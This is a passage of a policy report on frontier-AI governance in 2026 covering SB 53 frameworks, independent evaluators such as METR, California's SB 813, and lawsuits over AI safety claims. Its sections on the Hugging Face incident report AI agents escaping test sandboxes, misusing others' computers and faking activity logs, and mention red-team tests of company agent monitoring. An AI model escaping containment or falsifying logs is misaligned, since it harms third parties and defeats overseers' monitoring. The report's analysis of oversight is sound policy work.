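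OpenAI announced its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The delay does not prove a violation, because the law allows a developer to use an existing policy as its framework if the policy covers the ten topics. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is described in its own text as designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws.

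The division matters because SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from "its own frontier AI framework". If that framework is the compliance document, breaking a promise in the voluntary policy is not automatically a violation. The ban on false statements would still prohibit OpenAI from claiming to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not. But OpenAI could change the voluntary policy and then truthfully report that it was following the new version.

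Companies have a reasonable case for publishing a voluntary safety document separate from the one the law enforces. If every commitment were enforceable, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and a company could no longer publish tentative ideas about managing poorly understood risks. OpenAI says it uses its Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science of managing severe risks. Still, having two documents shows which promises each company is prepared to defend in court, and outsiders should give the others less weight when they assess what the law has achieved.

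OpenAI's legal framework is fairly specific about which abilities count as dangerous. For cyberattacks, it defines three tiers of ability. A model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

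The framework is much less specific about mitigations. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations", but the section on them does not assign a particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI also promises not to release a model until the remaining risk is at "acceptable" levels, and the company itself judges what is acceptable. To prove a breach of this promise, the attorney general would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI considered the risk too high and released the model anyway.

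OpenAI uses the same document as its full framework in California, but as the public summary of a different framework under the EU code. European regulators may therefore see commitments that Californians cannot.

The EU code has also affected what frameworks contain. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its legal framework now includes harmful manipulation, which the code names as a risk that developers must consider. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, so there is not yet a threshold that anyone could test a model against.

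### A loosened promise and an alleged breach

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped an unconditional commitment from earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

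The same revision tightened Anthropic's commitments to publish information. The company promised a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Readers may learn more about the danger, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the danger grows. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its pause commitment, because that commitment was in the voluntary policy.

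In the best-known alleged violation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

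OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the requirement as applying only to models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which its tests had not found. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

The dispute shows both the value of a published framework and its weakness. The Midas Project could compare a specific release with a specific promise, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards". But OpenAI wrote the promise, was the first to interpret it, and used its own tests to determine whether the condition applied. The legal framework it published in May has no comparable requirement in its section on mitigations, so a similar complaint about a later model would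 have less basis. OpenAI has good reason to clarify an ambiguous rule, but a company that has just faced such a complaint also has a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

### How outside groups score the documents

Several groups graded developers in 2025, before SB 53 applied, so their scores could serve as a baseline for judging later documents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked experts to grade seven companies for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index*, using 33 indicators that covered both the companies' documents and their conduct. Only three of the seven reported substantively testing their models for abilities that could assist large-scale biological or cyber terrorism, according to CSIS.

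The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on promises they made at a 2024 summit in South Korea. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. In a December 2025 paper, its researchers rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project of academic researchers, checks 100 items of information about each company's main model, including its training data, testing and use.

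| Assessment | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2025 | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C−, xAI and Meta D |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Anthropic, B− | Other leading developers C or worse |
| SaferAI paper, December 2025 | 35% | Lowest 8% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Average about 40, xAI and Midjourney 14 |

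All four assessments found large gaps in the documents, but they are not independent measurements of safety. Advocacy groups chose the criteria for the first three, and the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed a great deal about its model, not that the model was safe. The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed both the indicators and the companies, so the fall does not prove that developers became more secretive.

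SaferAI found that a company combining the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Writing the industry's best existing practices into law would improve the weaker frameworks considerably but leave those gaps open.

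### Existing practice or evidence for later rules

CSIS argues that the laws that passed resembled what the industry already did, while more demanding proposals failed. California dropped a requirement for outside evaluators from SB 53, and its governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. New York removed a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. CSIS also notes that the same few companies, and many of the same experts, contributed to the American bills and the European code.

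Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point more favourably. Much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, which makes competition fairer for the companies that actually follow them. But their rivals can still make weaker promises.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher, concluding that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It rates the statute on ten principles using a four-level scale, and no rating is higher than "partial". Some of the low ratings are a little unfair. For example, the law scores zero for data stewardship, but it was meant to prevent catastrophes, not to settle who owns training data. The criticism is stronger on safety and accountability, where the analysis finds that the law neither bans dangerous releases nor requires independent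 audits.

Disclosure rules leave developers to decide whether to release a model. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. No authority could have forced it to do so, and another company might have released the model.

Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment defend SB 53 on different grounds. They argue that lawmakers face a dilemma, because acting early may fix bad rules in place while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. The state can then verify the claims and write better rules. (People who worked on the Carnegie report or advised on it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office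 that receives incident reports.)

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws for AEI, a conservative think tank. Bailey similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

This defence is compatible with CSIS's account, because a law can add little to current practice and still produce information that makes a stricter law possible. Whether SB 53 will do so depends on the quality of its information, which has two problems. Each developer defines its own danger thresholds, so readers cannot compare one company's "Tier 2" with another's. Developers also write their own summaries about their internal models, which may be the most capable, and send them to the state confidentially. New York is better able to fix both problems because its office has rule-making power and could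 require common definitions and additional reports.

Congress might replace the state laws before they have produced much evidence. A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, contains similar duties but would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to CSIS. In October, the White House and several leading developers released a joint commitment on frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls this voluntary document a path towards a standard for self-regulation. If the commitment replaced the state laws without an equivalent federal duty, developers could again revise or ignore their frameworks without a legal penalty. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard requires equally rigorous audits, but Congress could override this condition.

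## Having outsiders check what developers report

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety tests, runs them and summarises the results. Some of its claims need little checking because customers can test them. If a developer advertises that its agent rarely deletes files, thousands of businesses will soon know whether that is true. But they can't find out how long the company tested the model, what the tests revealed or which models its staff use internally. Outside checks are most valuable on these subjects, because readers can't otherwise tell a false report from a true one. The carbon and mining rules that worked already had such checks, since independent verifiers had examined the British factories' emissions and government inspectors wrote the mines' citations.

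### Auditors who depended on their clients

Hiring an outsider does not guarantee an honest report. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false readings could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

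Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
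3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, but near the end the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of them too, without warning their auditors.

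| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

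About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that the reformed group also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories, so factories had good reason to fear an accurate report.

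Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also unusually easy to re-check, because two teams can sample the same pipe with the same equipment. Two honest teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at drawing those abilities out.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

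In corporate reporting, assurance is an outsider's opinion on whether a disclosure is accurate, and it comes in two levels. For limited assurance, the checker mainly questions staff and looks for odd figures, then reports that it found nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, the checker also tests the company's controls and traces a sample of figures to the original records. It then states that the report is accurate in all material respects.

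Suppose a developer reports 12 serious incidents. A checker giving limited assurance might ask how staff counted them and why the total changed since last year. For reasonable assurance, the checker would also search a sample of the logs for incidents the staff missed. The EU requires only limited assurance for sustainability reports, while California's SB 253 starts with limited assurance for emissions and moves to reasonable assurance in 2030.

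Research on sustainability reports gives some support for having outsiders check them, a practice known as assurance. Brian Ballou and three co-authors found in 2018 that companies with assured reports were more likely to restate earlier figures, which suggests that checkers find mistakes. But companies that volunteer for assurance may be more careful anyway, and correcting a pollution figure does not reduce pollution. In an experiment by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), assurance made readers trust a report more, but a higher level of assurance increased trust further only when a large accounting firm did the checking. A company that mainly wants to be trusted may therefore see little reason to pay for the higher level.

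An assurance opinion covers the report, not the product. A checker could give reasonable assurance that an agent failed 4 of 200 tests without judging whether the tests were hard enough.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most ambitious arrangement for AI so far is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some details would help criminals or are commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути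 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the main terms:

- METR's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture.
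- METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal what it removed.

METR's reports of 5 November show what such access can add. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged in its public risk report that AI was greatly speeding up its research, but put the speed-up at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they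 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that judgement with the same confidence from the public report alone.

Outside review can also improve a company's report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and wrote in May that it expected the company to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one.

Redaction is the main weakness of these outside checks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories in its announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing. They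 still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible readings.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help other developers move faster, but conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable because the material would not help Anthropic's rivals if the committee kept it secret. Members of Parliament may not be able to evaluate the evidence themselves, but a government body with technical staff, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could check METR's work as the engineering colleges checked the work of Gujarat's auditors.

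### Checking what the models did

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research did another kind of check, investigating what the models had done and why. METR read thousands of log entries on company laptops, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their work revealed that the models had faked activity logs.

If models can falsify logs, a checker also has to test the system that records them. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026. One was at Anthropic in March. The other, at OpenAI, involved a Redwood employee, and METR published it in October. Each took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities in how the company monitored its own agents.

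### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law creates a category of state-designated checkers called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to decide which organisations qualify.

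An earlier draft would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups, which will include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their methods, governance, funding and application details. The law does not require them to publish what they found at any developer. A developer could therefore hire a respected verifier, receive a bad assessment and keep it private, unless another law or the contract required publication.

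A companion law signed the same day requires auditors to register with the state, from 2029, before selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Legislators removed that restriction, so an auditor could still write a favourable report in the hope of being hired soon afterwards.

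### Choosing and paying the checker

The three arrangements answer the main design questions differently.

| | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | The developer, if it wants one |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR's donors | The developer may pay |
| Access | Three scheduled visits a year | Close to an employee's | Not specified |
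| Who may redact | Nobody | Anthropic | The verifier, in its reports to the state |
| Required re-checking | 20% of readings | None | None |

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can start quickly and will probably show more to people it trusts, but it can also choose a lenient evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, so random assignment would achieve less, and paying evaluators independently and re-checking their work would matter more. Elon Musk has proposed that rival companies test one another's models (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the expertise, but they might exaggerate each other's faults or agree to overlook them.

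If developers pay evaluators, the supply of evaluators can grow with demand. SB 813 allows reasonable market fees but forbids payment that depends on the result. But even a flat fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the client if the client decides whether to hire it again. A levy on developers, paid into a central fund, would avoid this. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its AI office, so a levy for evaluations would not be much of a change.

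Evaluators with employee-like access can discover what a developer omitted from its report. Scheduled visits are cheaper and expose fewer secrets, but researchers in Gujarat noted that a factory expecting an auditor could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A rule could require employee-like access only at developers of the most capable models and let evaluators choose a sample of records to inspect at the others.

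Developers know best which details would help a competitor, so they need some power to redact. But they also have an interest in hiding embarrassing results. METR's right to criticise redactions discourages abuse, but giving a regulator the unredacted report would be a stronger safeguard.

The hardest choice is how far to hold evaluators liable. If victims can sue them for negligence, evaluators have a reason to look carefully. But no nonprofit could pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of lawsuits might leave only evaluators whose opinions are too hedged to be useful. It would be fairer to hold evaluators liable for false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run a test they skipped, and leave developers liable for harm from their models. SB 813 provides for suspending or removing a bad verifier but sets no damages. Under the bill, an audit that follows an identified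 standard is also relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues a developer for harm. That encourages developers to get audits, and perhaps to prefer lenient auditors.

### Security, expertise and capture

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The danger should fall further if outsiders use the developer's own laptops and offices, because less material has to leave the building.

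The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. METR raised commitments of about $71m in six months, so money may not be its main constraint, but it has to recruit from the same small group of people as the developers. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would take up less of the experts' time, because a less experienced team could re-run them as a check.

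SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the engagement.

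METR is at least free of the financial dependence that corrupted Gujarat's audits. It accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR says it also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although it makes significant free use of the companies' models. Its November reviews, published after Gyges wrote, criticised Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company, which is some evidence against capture. The complaint about authority still stands, because METR can report that a warning threshold may have been crossed but cannot delay a release.

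METR once avoided calling itself an auditor for similar reasons. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, not as "meaningful oversight". Access has improved greatly since then, but an audit like Gujarat's also needs a regulator prepared to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that companies must also be required to fix the deficiencies testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would at least stop a developer from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

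### Employees as a check

Employees can notice a skipped test months before an outside evaluator does and tell the evaluator where to look, but they risk their careers by speaking up. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who manage the risk of serious incidents. It excludes contractors, and probably a salesperson who hears that the company misled a customer about its tests. It applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist or an embedded evaluator is not protected. The report must also concern either a danger that meets the statute's threshold for catastrophic risk or a violation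 of the statute. An engineer who expects a model to kill ten people would therefore be protected only if the company had also broken the statute.

California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees who report lawbreaking to the government. But a developer can take serious risks without breaking any law, especially if its safety framework contains few commitments. Anthropic's invitation to its staff to talk to METR partly fills this gap, but the company can withdraw it. A rule requiring outside evaluation could give every employee and contractor a legally protected right to speak to the evaluator in confidence. AB 1405 already forbids registered auditors from punishing their own staff for whistleblowing, so an evaluator's employees would have some protection if they reported that their employer had ignored what they learned.

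## Punishing misleading claims without encouraging silence

An employee or evaluator who catches a developer making a false statement still needs someone with the power to penalise the developer. Since 2024, American regulators have punished false claims about AI, mostly from small companies that exaggerated what their products could do. In 2026, governments also began to sue or investigate the biggest developers over their safety claims. A company can avoid these penalties, lawsuits and investigations by making sure its claims are true, or by making fewer claims.

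### Overstated capabilities

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Its later cases involved Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, and Nate, a private shopping app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought similar cases over products sold to consumers, schools and businesses.

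| Company | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI learned from clients' data to pick investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 fine |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
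| Nate (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors did the work, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Fraud charges against the founder |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners would detect weapons at school entrances | They missed some, including a knife later used to stab a student | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
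| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test found 53% | Order to stop, no fine |

All of these companies except Nate settled. The row on Nate lists what the authorities alleged when they charged its founder, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42m from investors.

Workado's accuracy claim was easy for the FTC to challenge because it gave a percentage. If the company had called its tool "highly accurate" instead, the agency would have had to argue about how accurate a tool must be to fit that description.

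The payments in the table total $593,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. The charges against Saniger are more frightening to an executive. Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but each of the two criminal counts against him carries up to 20 years in prison.

Evolv's case is the closest to safety-washing, because people relied on its scanners for protection. But Evolv's claim was about what a product could do, and a knife that got past a scanner was good evidence against it. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have brought a case against a frontier developer over its safety claims.

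### Overstated safety

The FTC's inquiry is at the earliest stage, and the agency has not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of anything. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports by CBS and ABC that the FTC opened the inquiry in the summer and is looking for unfair or deceptive acts under the FTC Act. On 14 October it sent both companies formal demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that, according to Axios's source, each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies advertised with what they did.

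In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The state is also suing the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The assurances it disputes include LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida's evidence includes a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. That might disprove a promise of accuracy, but it is little evidence of whether the protections for teenagers work.

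Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of breaking their consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want a court to restrict self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values, which goes far beyond correcting misleading claims. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

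The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. In fact, the state says, agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI missed or ignored the signs. The state also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

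OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit against the company appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

| Action | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
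|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | FTC Act | Collecting documents |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | State deceptive practices law, fraud, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Allegations only |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Each state's consumer protection law | Allegations only |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Allegations only |

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of OpenAI's safety claims was false. The caption of California's complaint names two old, general laws but not SB 53, which was barely a year old and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still play some part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the Unfair Competition Law was probably easier to use than SB 53, because the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the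 public, not that they concerned a risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

The nuisance claim, by contrast, doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. If a court agrees that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a weak sandbox, OpenAI would be liable even if it had published nothing about safety. This kind of claim gives a developer no reason to keep quiet, whereas every claim based on deception does.

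### Vague promises are hard to attack

American courts usually dismiss investors' suits over puffery, meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. JPMorgan Chase had called its risk management "highly disciplined" while doing business with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit against the bank, reasoning that every bank says such things.

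In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a judge treated general praise differently from specific claims. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, and in 2023 the SEC sued the company for misleading investors about its security. The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about press releases and blog posts that praised the company's commitment to security. He let one important claim continue, about a web page that said SolarWinds followed particular practices, such as requiring strong passwords and limiting who could reach which systems. The SEC said the company often did neither. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the page was false.

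An AI developer's lawyer would conclude from this that the company should delete the page and keep the press releases. A specific claim such as "we test our agents in a sandbox with no internet access" can lead to a trial, while a vague one such as "We are deeply committed to safety" is nearly immune from legal challenge. OpenAI's alleged statements about sandboxes and monitoring are fairly concrete, so a puffery defence may not help it much.

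Companies are most exposed to legal action when they publish figures. After the explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, investors alleged that the company had boasted about its safety while understating its injury rate. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265m. Rules that require figures therefore help readers compare companies, and they also make companies publish statements that can be disproved.

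### Warnings about harm that has already happened

A risk factor that says a harm could happen can mislead readers if the harm has already begun. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue on that principle, and Alphabet settled for $350m in 2024.

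The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was true because the misuse had not yet harmed its business, but the judges let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the case.

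Other federal courts are more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and some neighbouring states, wrote in a case against the owner of Taco Bell that cautionary statements are not meant to educate investors about present harms. The Ninth Circuit's stricter rule matters more for AI because it binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters. It could also apply to some of the filings in Chincholikar and Chawla's study that contained only general language about AI incidents. An investor would have to show that the incident was material and that the company already knew about it when it wrote the warning.

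In October 2024 the SEC applied the same idea to four companies affected by the SolarWinds hack. Unisys paid $4m, Avaya $1m, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers stole gigabytes of data. Avaya had mentioned stolen emails but not that hackers had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

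Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented because they thought the SEC was judging the companies with hindsight, and that others would respond by filling their risk factors with immaterial events. That is a real danger, but it is less harmful than describing a serious break-in that has already happened as a possibility, because readers can skip trivial incidents but can't act on a serious one they don't know about. Peirce and Uyeda are now in the commission's majority, so developers who use this sort of wording probably have more to fear from investors and state prosecutors than from the SEC.

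### Saying nothing

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company that had said nothing about a threat to its business. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to cut the permitted sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5%. When the company later reported that customers were giving up their storage contracts, its shares fell by about 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules had required it to disclose the threat.

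The court unanimously held that investors could sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main ban on misleading statements, only over half-truths and not over pure omissions. Half-truths are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In the court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth.

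Consider a listed developer whose new model fails half its tests for resisting hidden instructions (an invented case):

- If its annual report doesn't mention testing, it has made a pure omission, and investors cannot sue over it under that rule.
- If it writes "We test every model before release", it may have told a half-truth.
- If it reports the 50% failure rate, nobody can say that it hid the problem, but anyone harmed by the agent can quote the figure.

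The first choice is the safest and gives readers the least information. Two limits on *Macquarie* make that choice less appealing. The SEC can still act against a company that omits something SEC rules require, and investors can sue over required facts missing from the registration statement for a share offering. So Anthropic took more legal risk with omissions from its prospectus than it will with omissions from its annual reports. Both limits apply only when a rule requires the fact, and no federal rule requires a developer to publish its failure rate.

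### What greenwashing penalties achieved

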